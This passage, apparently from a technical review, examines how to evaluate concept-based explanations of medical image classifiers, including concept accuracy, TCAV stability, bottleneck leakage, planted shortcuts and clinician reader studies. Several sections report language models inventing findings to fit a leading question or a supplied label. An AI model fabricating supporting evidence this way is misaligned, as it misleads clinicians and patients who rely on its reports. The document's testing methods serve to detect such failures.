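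A model that diagnoses more accurately does not necessarily identify concepts more accurately. Patrício and colleagues compared CBVLM, which prompts a vision-language model for each concept and then for the diagnosis, with a conventional concept bottleneck on 320 derm7pt lesions. CBVLM had a higher F1 for the diagnosis (83.1 vs. 75.7) but a lower F1 for the concepts (59.6 vs. 67.1). Comparing only the diagnoses would favor CBVLM, even though its explanations would contain more mistakes.

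Rare concepts are the hardest to detect. In a set of 1,601 chest X-rays, only four showed an abnormality labelled "pleural other", and none of the 12 models that Patrício and colleagues tested detected it. An average over all concepts can hide this failure, even though a rare finding may be the one a doctor most needs to know about.

### How errors add up in a sentence

A diagnosis is one claim, but an explanation contains several. Suppose a program checks five concepts and is right about each 80% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that it is right about all five is

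$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33,$$

so two explanations in three contain at least one error. To get all five right for 90% of lesions, the program would have to be right about each concept 98% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster, for example in blurred photographs, which would raise the share of flawless explanations above 33%. It could not exceed 80%, though, because each single concept is wrong in 20% of cases.

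These errors include omissions, which a reader may not notice. When an explanation does name a concept, how often it is wrong depends on how common the concept is. Suppose 20 of 100 lesions have a blue-whitish veil, close to the proportion in derm7pt, and the detector is right for 80% of the lesions with a veil and 80% of those without. It finds 16 of the 20 veils and wrongly reports a veil in 16 of the other 80 lesions. Half of the explanations that mention a veil are wrong, even though the detector is 80% accurate.

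Lucieri and colleagues treat the concept scores as the evaluation of ExAID's text and did not count how many whole sentences were correct. Such a count would also require checking the words "moderate", "strong" and "despite", for which the datasets have no labels.

### When the experts disagree

An expert label is an opinion, and another expert might have given a different one. Suppose that every lesion either has streaks or doesn't, and that each dermatologist gets this right 90% of the time. A perfect program would then match one dermatologist's labels only 90% of the time. A program exactly as good as a dermatologist would match them when both are right or both are wrong:

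$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82.$$

A score of 82% would therefore match human performance, and a developer who kept working towards 100% would mostly be training the program to copy one person's labelling habits.

Dermatologists' own scores give some evidence of how closely a program can be expected to match expert labels. In *DermoGPT*, Ru, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave dermatologists and AI models the same multiple-choice questions about skin images. The dermatologists scored 83% on questions about dermoscopic features, with derm7pt's labels as the answer key, and 92% on questions about features visible in ordinary photographs, such as crusts. At 83% per concept, a dermatologist would match all five of a lesion's labels only 39% of the time if the errors were independent. Requiring a program to match all five is therefore a harsh standard, which is one reason not to treat every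 mismatch as a mistake.

Dermatologists also disagree more about descriptions than about diagnoses. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (2026), dermatologists rated several models' written reasoning. Their agreement was excellent on whether the diagnosis was correct, but only moderate to good on whether the reasoning was specific and factual.

A program can exceed the ceiling on familiar data by learning its own annotators' threshold for applying a label, but it loses that advantage when other annotators supply the labels. Some of ExAID's drop on the competition images may therefore reflect disagreement between two groups of experts. To find out how much, the same dermatologists would have to relabel a sample from each dataset.

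### What newer models achieve

UniCon, a concept bottleneck built on a medical vision-language model, has some of the best recent results for dermoscopic concepts. Wu, Tan and colleagues designed it to work across hospitals that use different vocabularies (*Open-Linguistic Concept Unified Learning for Cross-Site Interpretable Dermatology Image Diagnosis*, 2026). It stores each concept as a set of texts, including a description, synonyms, borderline cases and look-alikes. They trained it on derm7pt and a set of ordinary skin photographs, then tested it on PH² without further training. The table compares concept detection by UniCon, two other systems that use language, and a standard bottleneck.

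| System | F1 on derm7pt | AUC on derm7pt | F1 on PH² | AUC on PH² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.738 | 0.861 | 0.682 | 0.725 |
| LaBo | 0.777 | 0.902 | 0.726 | 0.772 |
| MAKE | 0.780 | 0.901 | 0.732 | 0.785 |
| UniCon | 0.778 | 0.910 | 0.739 | 0.779 |

The test sets contain only 101 and 120 lesions, so the differences between the three language-based systems are too small to show that one is better. All four systems lose accuracy on PH², and their AUC also falls, which means they are worse at ranking lesions by how much of a concept they show. A hospital could not fix this by adjusting the threshold for "present", because AUC does not depend on that threshold.

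Small differences between scores from different publications are weak evidence that one method is better than another. The standard bottleneck has a concept F1 of 0.738 on derm7pt here but 0.671 in the CBVLM tests, which used different test images and a different list of concepts. That gap is larger than UniCon's lead over the bottleneck. ExAID's scores of 59 to 79 are not directly comparable with these either.

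General-purpose models did much worse in the tests by Ru and colleagues. The best of them, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored 53% on the dermoscopic questions, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 39% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 30%. DermoGPT, which Ru and colleagues trained on 211,243 skin images, reached 57%, far below the dermatologists' 83%. The general models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

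More labels should help. *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology* (2026) introduces SkinLex, which combines clinicians' annotations with concepts that a language model extracted from experts' written descriptions. SkinLex is five times the size of SkinCon, an earlier collection of a few thousand photographs. But it uses SkinCon's vocabulary, which has terms such as "plaque" and "nodule" for describing ordinary photographs, so it will do little to improve detection of streaks.

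### Chest X-rays and the choice of concepts

For chest X-rays, radiologists' reports can supply the labels. In *Transparent and Clinically Interpretable AI for Lung Cancer Detection in Chest X-Rays*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2024) used such reports to build an early version of ClinicXAI, a concept bottleneck model that classifies X-rays as cancerous or healthy. A radiologist marked the relevant phrases in 100 reports, which yielded 28 concepts. A program then searched 2,374 reports for these concepts, skipping negated mentions.

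The model's top concept initially matched the report only 27.3% of the time. After the radiologist merged the 28 concepts into six, including "mass", "nodule" and "unremarkable", the match rate rose to 97.1%. Some of the earlier errors were artificial, because "nodular opacity" and "nodular opacities" had counted as different concepts. But merging the concepts also made the task easier. Half of the X-rays were normal, so a program that always answered "unremarkable" would now be right about half the time. Broad concepts are easier to get right but give a doctor less to check, so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without the list of concepts.

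The successor, XpertXAI, distinguishes healthy X-rays from five conditions, including lung cancer and pneumonia, using 17 concepts. Its explanation is the two highest-scoring concepts. In *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) compared these explanations on 3,590 X-rays with text from CXR-LLaVA, a language model that writes radiology reports, and XCBs, a bottleneck that finds its own concepts in reports without an expert's list.

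| System | Precision | Recall | F1 in the preprint's table | F1 in the published version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XpertXAI | 0.772 | 0.882 | 0.823 | 0.842 |
| XCBs | 0.598 | 0.854 | 0.703 | 0.799 |
| CXR-LLaVA | 0.713 | 0.418 | 0.527 | 0.658 |

The F1 scores in the published version are inconsistent with the precision and recall reported beside them, and they make XpertXAI's lead look smaller than it does in the preprint, where the scores are consistent. The systems rank in the same order in both versions.

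The comparison favours XpertXAI in other respects. It was trained on the kind of labels the test used, while XCBs had to discover its concepts. XCBs also named five concepts per X-ray instead of two, which lowers precision whenever the report mentions only one or two. CXR-LLaVA's low recall is harder to explain by the test setup. In the earlier ClinicXAI study, CXR-LLaVA captured the right concept in only 48.3% of the reports on cancer.

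CXR-LLaVA's answers also depended on how the question was worded. When Rafferty and colleagues asked whether any features of a healthy X-ray indicated lung cancer, it usually reported none, but when they asked which features indicated lung cancer, it often described some that did not exist. A free-text rationale for a given label answers the second kind of question, so a wrong label may produce invented findings to support it.

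### One radiologist's verdict

Rafferty and colleagues also asked a radiologist with over ten years of experience to score the explanations for 40 cancerous and 20 healthy X-rays, from 0 (clinically irrelevant) to 3 (fully relevant). This time they included heatmaps for a separate image classifier, made with Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. LIME and SHAP hide random parts of an image and record how the prediction changes. The heatmaps mostly scored 0, often because they highlighted clear lung or areas outside the lungs. XpertXAI's explanations scored 3 for every healthy X-ray and most of the cancerous ones. The radiologist's only complaint was that XpertXAI sometimes confused masses with nodules.

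One X-ray showed a mass at the hilum, where blood vessels and airways enter the lung. XpertXAI named "mass" and "irregular hilum". XCBs found the mass but also reported a consolidation that was not there, and scored 2. CXR-LLaVA missed the mass, suggested a collapsed lung, and scored 0. LIME and Grad-CAM also scored 0, and SHAP scored 1.

The gap is large, but it comes from one reader and 60 images. The same radiologist may have both chosen XpertXAI's concepts and judged the results, since the paper mentions only one consultant. The radiologist could not be blinded to which explanations were heatmaps. On a healthy X-ray, the word "unremarkable" is a complete answer, while a heatmap has to highlight something even though there is no abnormality. The heatmaps also explained a weaker classifier, which may have caused some of their failures. The scores support only the conclusion that this radiologist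 found expert-chosen concepts much more sensible than heatmaps for lung X-rays. They measure plausibility, and adding a second radiologist could change them considerably.

### The same test for heatmaps

A heatmap doesn't name a concept, so researchers compare it with the region that an expert has outlined. Saporta, Gui and colleagues tested seven heatmap methods this way in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022). They also had radiologists outline the findings independently, as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM generally located findings best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM did worst relative to the radiologists on small findings and those with complicated shapes.

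Later tests have not reversed that result. Rafferty and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM with radiologists' boxes on 921 chest X-rays, and all three often missed the relevant region. The methods also differed in which pixels they ranked as most important to the same classifier. The 2026 brain tumour benchmark is consistent with these findings.

Maps from models designed to locate concepts do better, but unevenly. In *ViConEx-Med*, Patrício and colleagues measured the overlap between such maps and expert masks with the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of both areas. If a map covers 200 pixels, the expert's region covers 100 and they share 60, the score is 120/300, or 40%. The full version of their model scored 79% for dermoscopic features and 40% for retinal lesions, which can be tiny. Across all datasets, when the model detected a concept correctly,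 the brightest point of the concept's map fell inside the right region only 53% of the time.

High overlap can also be misleading. On the same dermoscopic images, the group's 2023 bottleneck model had a Dice score of 78%, but its AUC for detecting concepts was 0.56, barely above chance. Its training keeps the maps inside the lesion, and features such as a pigment network can fill much of a lesion, so a map may overlap well even if the model doesn't recognize the concept. Conversely, if a classifier relied on a marker in the corner of an X-ray, an accurate heatmap would highlight the marker and overlap poorly with the expert labels.

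### Why similar wording proves little

Developers often score longer generated reports by their similarity to a human-written reference. BLEU, for example, counts how many of the words and short phrases in the generated text also occur in the reference. Nie and colleagues used BLEU and similar measures to score reports written with ConceptCLIP.

Measures of word overlap, such as BLEU, can score a sentence that reverses the meaning above a correct paraphrase. For example, if the reference is "strong evidence of streaks and blue-whitish veil", the sentence "no evidence of streaks or blue-whitish veil" matches five of its seven words (71%). "Streaks clearly visible, with a bluish haze" matches only one of the seven (14%), although it describes nearly the same lesion. BLEU also counts longer matching phrases, but these favour the wrong sentence too.

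Checking for findings instead of words avoids this problem but creates another when few patients in the test set are sick. Nie and colleagues point out that most X-rays in one common test set are normal, so a model that always reports a normal X-ray can score well. They use this to explain why ConceptCLIP scored lower than an older model on that set.

A language model can also judge the explanations. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?*, an automated judge closely matched clinicians' verdicts on diagnosis and severity, but this does not show that it can judge descriptions of visual features such as streaks. Ru and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare descriptions of skin lesions with references that dermatologists had revised. Dermatologists' own descriptions scored only 73 out of 100, so a score in the seventies could mean that a description is as good as an expert's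 or that a fifth of its findings are wrong.

When fixed rules generate the text, as in ExAID, the wording never varies. An evaluator can therefore compare each named concept directly with the experts' labels and report precision and recall for each concept.

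## Testing whether the network uses the concepts it names

Suppose ExAID reports "melanoma, because of strong evidence of streaks". Even if every expert agrees that the lesion has streaks, they may not be why the network diagnosed melanoma. The linear classifier detects streaks using one direction in a layer's activity, and the rest of the network may compute the diagnosis from a different direction.

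The invented layer with two numbers shows how. Its streaks direction was (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient of the melanoma score is (0.8, −0.6), the directional derivative is

$$0.8 \times 0.6 - 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.$$

Streaks could be perfectly detectable in this layer even if a small step towards them left the melanoma score unchanged. In a real layer with 100,352 numbers, the derivative is almost never exactly zero. Moving in nearly any direction, including a meaningless one, changes the score slightly, so a developer needs tests to tell a real influence from an accidental one.

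### Controls with meaningless concepts

Kim and colleagues introduced a significance test for TCAV that compares a concept with directions fitted to random images, to rule out the possibility that any arbitrary direction would have scored as well. Lucieri and colleagues used a version of it in their 2020 skin lesion study, and most concepts passed. The general concept "pigment network" failed because its influence on the nevus score did not differ significantly from that of the random directions.

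The control with random labels is too easy for medical concepts, because streaks are correlated with the diagnosis and random labels are not. The team also excluded melanomas and nevi from the control images, so those images showed other skin conditions.

A stricter control would shuffle the streaks labels separately among the melanomas and among the nevi. The images labeled as having streaks would then include the same share of melanomas as before, but the label would no longer depend on whether an image shows streaks. If the direction computed from the real labels moved the melanoma score no more than the directions computed from shuffled labels, the correlation between streaks and the diagnosis would explain the whole result.

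### Repeating the fit

A CAV also depends on which example images the researcher samples. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) warn in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that the same network and concept can yield a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, where 0.5 means the concept has no consistent influence. They proved that the variance of a CAV falls roughly as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random counterexamples, and confirmed this on images, text and tables. The variance of the directional derivatives falls at the same rate.

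The TCAV score may not show whether the network uses a concept, because it counts only the signs of the derivatives. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) explain in *α-TCAV* that a concept with almost no influence has derivatives close to zero, so tiny errors in the CAV flip their signs. More data makes the CAV more precise, but for a truly neutral concept the sign is still as likely to be positive as negative.

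ExAID uses "despite" for a concept when the estimated derivative is negative. Suppose the true derivative for streaks is 0.01, and refitting the CAV gives normally distributed estimates around it with a standard deviation of 0.02. Then 31% of refits would give a negative sign and list streaks as evidence against the diagnosis. Using four times as many examples would halve the standard deviation and reduce this to 16%. If the true derivative is zero, half of the refits would produce "despite", however many examples are used.

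Schnoor and colleagues replace the yes-or-no vote with a gradual one, $\Phi(\alpha S)$, where $S$ is the derivative, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\alpha$ sets the steepness. A large positive derivative counts as nearly 1 and a derivative near zero as about one half. With one choice of $\alpha$, the result is a calibrated probability that the concept's influence is positive. A program like ExAID could write "streaks detected, influence unclear" when this probability is close to one half.

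ExAID averages its CAVs over 200 fits, which removes much of the scatter. But each fit uses a different split of the same small pool of labelled lesions, so the average keeps any peculiarities of that pool. A new collection of lesions might give a different direction.

### Changing the layer

Whether a network appears to use a concept can depend on which layer the researcher tests. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) studies this with Elements, a generated dataset of images containing simple shapes with controlled colours and textures, so the researchers know which concepts a correct network must use. In one test, the concept "cross" appeared to raise the score for "solid red squares" in one layer and lower it in the next. The shape detectors were more than 93% accurate in every layer, so poor detection cannot explain the contradiction.

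Nicolson and colleagues measured how often layers disagree about the direction of a concept's influence. Their score is 1 if all layers agree and 0 if the layers split evenly, so agreement among three layers out of four gives 0.5. The average was 0.84 on Elements, where 23% of the individual scores were 0.5 or lower, and 0.87 for a standard photograph classifier, where 14% were. They suspect that different layers encode different components of the same concept.

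They recommend fitting CAVs in several layers. For each concept, ExAID uses only the layer where it detects that concept best. This is a sensible way to decide whether streaks are present, but the sign of a concept's influence in that layer may not be representative.

### When one direction carries two concepts

Correlated concepts cause the most serious problem for medical CAVs. Suppose a class score depends only on triangles, so its gradient points along the "triangle" direction. The derivative along the "red" direction is then proportional to the cosine similarity of the two directions. If that similarity is just 0.1, the derivative is positive for every image, and red gets the maximum TCAV score of 1 even though the class score does not depend on colour.

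Nicolson and colleagues produced this error with the Elements dataset. In one version, every combination of colour and shape was equally likely, and only stripes and triangles scored high across several layers for the class "striped triangles". In another version, only triangles could be red, and red also scored high for that class. The network trained on the second version still recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, so it probably did not need red to identify them.

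They then trained a melanoma classifier on dermoscopic images and fitted CAVs for 12 clinical concepts from derm7pt and three possible shortcuts: rulers, dark corners and dark borders. With random images as counterexamples, the clinical concept detectors were only 50% to 65% accurate. Using lesions that lacked the concept instead raised this to between 60% and 75%, while the shortcut detectors reached 80% to 90%.

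The TCAV scores looked reassuring because atypical and irregular features raised the melanoma score, as in the 2020 study by Lucieri and colleagues. But with the better counterexamples, concepts with opposite meanings often had the most similar directions. For example, the direction for regular blood vessels resembled only the one for irregular vessels. Nicolson and colleagues suspect this happened because both CAVs used the same counterexamples. They concluded that neither set of clinical CAVs could produce meaningful scores.

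Unreliable CAVs produced the same agreement with a dermatology textbook, so this agreement is weak evidence that a network reasons like a dermatologist. Nicolson and colleagues list the 2020 study among those that could have benefited from checks for entanglement and consistency across layers.

They also recommend checking whether a CAV depends on position. Their clinical CAVs drew mostly on the centre of the image, where dermoscopic photographs usually show the lesion. A CAV like this might miss streaks in a lesion photographed off-centre.

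### Changing the image and watching the diagnosis

Editing the image tests the network's behaviour without a CAV. When Storås and colleagues pasted instruments into images of the digestive tract, they found that the network depended on the instruments, which TCAV had failed to show.

Removing streaks from a photograph is harder than adding a ruler, because painting over them may also change the lesion's outline and average darkness. Either change could alter the network's diagnosis. A fair test would compare the edit with one of similar size that leaves the streaks intact.

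A developer can edit the network's activity instead of painting. The first invented lesion had a raw streaks score of 1.0, and its nevus score had a derivative of −0.22 along the streaks direction. A step of length 1.0 against that direction would bring the streaks score to zero and, if the gradient stayed constant, raise the nevus score by 0.22. Comparing this rise with the changes produced by equally long steps in random directions would show whether it is large. But the edited activity may not correspond to any possible photograph, and if the streaks direction also encodes darkness, the step removes some darkness too.

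CoCoX, which explains chest X-ray classifiers, searches for changes to the network's activity that flip its diagnosis. Sadashivaiah and colleagues compared the concepts it selected with the signs radiologists use. When CoCoX explained DenseNet121, a standard image network, the ten concepts with the largest weights included on average 78% of the primary signs of pleural effusion. This comparison tests how plausible the explanations are. The search can only combine concepts from its bank, so it might return the same textbook signs for a network that relied on something outside the bank. Sadashivaiah and colleagues did not measure how faithful the activity changes were to the network, and left that to future work.

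Researchers can use carefully matched real patients instead of edited images. Wu and colleagues cite a hip fracture classifier whose AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.52, close to chance, when the test compared patients matched on personal characteristics and hospital procedures. An explanation that gave a broken bone as the reason for the classifier's predictions would have been wrong in many of these cases, even when the bone was broken.

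### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced the best-known faithfulness test for saliency maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). It checks only whether a map depends on what the network has learned. They replaced the learned weights with random ones, starting at the output, and compared the maps before and after. Grad-CAM's maps changed, as they should, but maps from Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient method, hardly changed, so they mostly traced edges in the photograph.

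The heatmaps in the 2026 brain tumour benchmark passed the same test, although many of them missed the tumour.

A similar test would be useful for concepts. A developer could refit the detector for blue-whitish veil in an untrained copy of the network. Random filters pass on some information about colour, so the detector might work there too. If so, its accuracy in the trained network would not show that the network had learned anything about veils from training.

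### Planting a shortcut

A direct way to test an explanation is to train a network with a known fault and see whether the explanation reveals it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. The task for the hand X-rays was to estimate bone age, and they marked every image of a child before puberty with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then added the mark to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as relying on the mark only if more than 85% of these images switched to the marked class. For a network to count as sound, fewer than 10% could switch.

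They compared each saliency map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The similarity measure is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. These are the results for the hand X-rays with a tag:

| Saliency method | Network relies on the tag | Network ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
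| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 |

The maps highlighted the tag when a network used it, but also in the network that ignored it. Guided Backprop was best at finding the tag but also produced the worst false positives, which fits its tendency to trace edges. The study did not include Grad-CAM.

TCAV gave fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes when Adebayo and colleagues tested for them by name, but it missed the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only the clinical concepts, the scores of the flawed and sound networks were statistically indistinguishable. Any text with a fixed clinical vocabulary, such as ExAID's, could therefore look the same for a flawed network as for a sound one.

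Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The flawed classifier got a median rating of 4 when shown without an explanation. Among people who had not been warned of a shortcut, every type of explanation lowered the median to 3, which is not a clear rejection. Among those who had been warned, only the group shown TCAV explanations rejected the classifier, with a median of 2.

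Nicolson and colleagues had a better outcome with TextCAVs. They trained a classifier on X-rays in which they had tied support devices to a collapsed lung, and most of the top sentences for that diagnosis mentioned the devices. The classifier's AUC for a collapsed lung was 0.81 on test images with the same bias but only 0.68 on ordinary ones, which confirmed that it had learned the bias. The share of relevant sentences changed little for the other four diagnoses, so the method linked the bias to the right diagnosis.

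TextCAVs succeeded because its sentences came from radiology reports, which often mention tubes and pacemakers. It would probably miss a blurred background, which radiologists have little reason to describe. The researchers also knew what to look for, because they had planted it themselves. They faced a stricter test in a competition, where they used TextCAVs to identify all four secret faults that the organisers had planted in photograph classifiers.

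### Hidden information in concept bottlenecks

Concept bottlenecks need a test for leakage, because concept scores can carry information beyond the concept itself. Suppose a network outputs 0.91 for streaks if other features of the lesion point to melanoma, and 0.89 if they do not. A text explanation would report "strong evidence of streaks" in both cases, but the final stage could use the difference to predict the diagnosis.

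*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrated leakage with artificial data in which the concepts had no relation to the class. A bottleneck with continuous concept scores still classified accurately. When the final stage received only yes-or-no values, accuracy fell to about 50%, the chance level. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) turns this difference into a measure:

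$$I_{\text{leakage}} = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c).$$

Here $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the diagnosis $y$, $c$ denotes the yes-or-no values, and $\hat{c}$ denotes the continuous scores. If the scores add no information about the diagnosis beyond the yes-or-no values, the leakage is zero.

A score can also leak information about other concepts. For example, the score for streaks might partly encode a blue-whitish veil, so a doctor who corrected the veil score would not remove all of the veil's influence. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes this from leakage about the diagnosis.

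Measuring accuracy does not reveal either kind of leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes that even accurately predicted concepts can leak. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) compares pairs of models with similar accuracy but different amounts of leakage.

A model can have a low leakage score even if it doesn't use its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), an ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052 for leakage about the class, and a model called ECBM scored 0.002. But ECBM predicted the class from the image instead of from its concepts, so there was little reason for class information to leak into them. A developer therefore also has to check that changing the concept values changes the diagnosis.

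*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a simple test in which the developer assigns each image the concept labels of another, randomly chosen image and retrains the model. The labels now contain no information about the image or its class, so a model that still classifies well must be passing information some other way. The paper reports strong leakage in a label-free bottleneck, whose final stage uses class information from continuous concept values. The chest X-ray bottleneck by Alam and colleagues also computes its diagnosis from continuous scores and should undergo similar tests. The melanoma model that counts detected characteristics is less prone to leakage, because a count of yes-or-no findings has no decimal places that could carry extra information.

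### When a language model writes the text

Even if the network uses its concepts, a language model can misreport them. It may add a finding, drop one or present a borderline score as certain. An evaluator can measure this by using a program to extract the findings from each text and comparing them with the list the language model received. Suppose 100 texts should report three concepts each, but they mention only 285 of the 300, along with 40 findings that were not on the list. The texts dropped 5% of the concepts, and 40 of the 325 findings they mention, or about one in eight, are additions. Extraction programs also make mistakes, so a person should check a sample.

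Changing one of the language model's inputs at a time is more informative. If the evaluator deletes "spiculated margins" from the list, the new text should no longer mention them, and the other findings should stay the same. If the evaluator reverses the diagnosis but keeps the findings, and the new text is just as confident, that would show that the language model justifies whatever label it receives. The evaluator also needs to generate several texts from identical inputs, because wording can vary by chance.

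The published evaluations of MedCBR and of the chest X-ray reports by Alam and colleagues did not count the findings that a language model added to the classifier's concepts or dropped from them.

### How ExAID does on these tests

In the ExAID paper, Lucieri and colleagues cite their 2020 study to support the claim that networks use dermatologists' concepts. But that study examined one layer of a different network. Networks that differ in design and training images may use different features, so ExAID's classifier needs its own tests.

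| Test | Result for ExAID |
|---|---|
| Detecting concepts in new images | Passed on lesions from its own sources, close to chance on outside images |
| Random-concept control | Most concepts passed in 2020, but on another network |
| Repeated fits | 200 fits averaged, variation not reported |
| Comparison of layers | Not reported |
| Entanglement of concepts | Not reported |
| Editing or removing a concept | Not reported |
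| Planted shortcut | Not reported |
| Agreement between text and scores | Passed by design, because fixed rules write the text |

ExAID's sentences are therefore best read as lists of detected features, each with an estimate of whether it counts for or against the diagnosis. Their use of "because" implies that these features caused the network's prediction, which has not been proven. However, the team removed images with systematic artefacts from the training data, which lowers the risk that the network learned to rely on rulers or similar cues.

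One of the missing tests would take little extra work, because ExAID already blurs the photograph patch by patch to draw its concept maps. If it also recorded the melanoma score each time, the developers could see whether blurring the same patches lowers both that score and the evidence of streaks. A mismatch would be a clear warning that the diagnosis may not rely on streaks, but a match would be weaker evidence that it does, because blurring a patch also removes everything else in it.

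### What a developer should report

A developer who presents a text as the reasons for a diagnosis should publish at least these results for the network on sale:

- the accuracy of each concept detector on images from other hospitals, and in an untrained copy of the network
- how often the sign of each concept's influence stays the same across repeated fits and across layers
- the similarity between concept directions, and a comparison with labels shuffled within each diagnosis
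- the change in the diagnosis after adding or removing a concept, compared with an unrelated edit of similar size
- whether people who don't know about a planted shortcut can find it from the explanations
- for a concept bottleneck, its accuracy after training on shuffled concept labels
- for text from a language model, the number of findings added and dropped, and the effect of reversing the diagnosis

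## Reader studies of concept-based explanations

In a reader study, clinicians diagnose a fixed set of images with different kinds of help, and the researchers compare the diagnoses with the known answers. Few teams have run reader studies of concept-based text. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer diagnosis. Most explained the diagnosis with images, and eight used text built on concepts that dermatologists know. ExAID's developers did not measure how their system affects dermatologists' decisions. The best evidence comes from two studies of a related melanoma system, which shows text and marked regions together.

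### A classifier that counts melanoma features

Tirtha Chanda, Katja Hauser and colleagues published the first of these studies, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, in 2024. Their classifier diagnoses melanoma when it detects at least two melanoma characteristics from a fixed list, such as "grey patterns" or "black dots or globules in the periphery of the lesion". The 14 dermatologists who annotated its 3,611 images already knew each diagnosis. They picked the characteristics that explained it and marked where they were.

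The explanation names the detected characteristics in wording modelled on ExAID's. It reports "strong evidence" of a characteristic if the calibrated score is above 0.7 and "some evidence" if it is lower. The system also outlines the image region that contributed to a characteristic's score, using a Grad-CAM map computed for that characteristic. The team first considered coloured heatmaps, but two consulting dermatologists objected that the colours hid the lesion and forced them to switch between two pictures.

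In all, 116 clinicians completed the study: 82 board-certified dermatologists, 33 residents and a nurse consultant. Each diagnosed 15 images, showing seven melanomas, seven nevi and one of these lesions a second time. They did so in three phases, with at least two weeks between phases:

1. No AI. The clinicians also chose characteristics from the list to justify each diagnosis and marked them on the image.
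2. The AI's diagnosis alone.
3. The AI's diagnosis with the text and the outlined regions.

The clinicians saw the same lesions each time, in the same order, but the researchers did not tell them so. The same classifier supplied the diagnoses in phases 2 and 3, so a difference between these phases can't come from a better AI. The team preregistered its hypotheses and analysis plan.

### More confidence, but hardly more accuracy

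The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity (the share of melanomas called melanoma) and specificity (the share of nevi called nevus). The clinicians could also choose "nevus (excise)", meaning they thought the mole was harmless but would remove it anyway. The preprint of *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports the results by phase. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

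| Measure | No AI | AI diagnosis | AI diagnosis with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% (63.8–68.7) | 72.3% (70.2–74.3) | 73.2% (71.0–75.3) |
| Sensitivity | 59.6% | 63.9% | 67.9% |
| Specificity | 72.8% | 80.8% | 78.6% |
| Melanomas the clinicians would remove | 74.5% | 90.3% | 90.5% |
| Nevi the clinicians would remove | 42.4% | 51.2% | 54.0% |
| Confidence in own diagnosis (1–10) | 6.66 (6.43–6.89) | 7.52 (7.43–7.60) | 7.78 (7.71–7.86) |
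| Trust in the AI's decision (1–10) | – | 6.72 (6.61–6.83) | 6.96 (6.84–7.10) |

The AI's diagnosis raised accuracy by about six percentage points. The explanation added 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant (P = 0.34). With the explanation, 52 clinicians did better than before, 34 did worse and 30 did the same.

The removal figures matter more to a patient than the labels do, and they are less encouraging. The explanation led clinicians to label more melanomas correctly, but they would already have removed nearly all of those lesions as suspicious nevi. With it, they would have removed about three more of every 100 harmless nevi and almost no additional melanomas. The preprint gives no confidence intervals for these figures, so the difference may be due to chance. Removing these nevi would also sometimes have been justified, since every nevus in the study came from a patient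 whose doctors had taken a biopsy. The dermatologists in the ExAID workshops hoped for a tool that prevents needless operations, but nothing in these results suggests that the explanations did so.

Confidence and trust clearly rose with explanations, but the size of the increase depends on how it is calculated. Based on image-by-image comparisons, the study reports increases of 12.25% in confidence (95% CI 9.06–15.74) and 17.52% in trust (13.74–21.6). On the ten-point scales, confidence rose by 0.26 points and trust by 0.24, or about 3.5% each. The difference is probably due to averaging percentage changes. If a clinician's trust rises from 2 to 4 on one image and falls from 4 to 2 on another, the changes are +100% and −50%, which average +25% even though mean trust is still 3. The ten-point figures give a better idea of the effect, which is small.

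### When the AI was wrong

Greater trust in the AI helps only when its diagnosis is correct. With explanations, the clinicians agreed with the AI on 79.5% of images instead of 77.1%, an increase of 2.4 points (95% CI 0.65 to 4.2). When the AI was wrong, their agreement rose from 63% to 67.9%, but this increase of 4.8 points was not significant (95% CI −1.2 to 10.9). The explanations may have done no harm in these cases, or they may have led clinicians to accept about one more of every ten wrong diagnoses.

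The interval is wide because each clinician saw few errors. The classifier's balanced accuracy was 81%, so it got about three of a clinician's 15 images wrong, and one changed answer moved that clinician's agreement rate on those images by about 33 points. The researchers compared trust when clinician and AI agreed (7.55) with trust when they disagreed (4.8), but in the main results they did not compare trust in correct and incorrect diagnoses.

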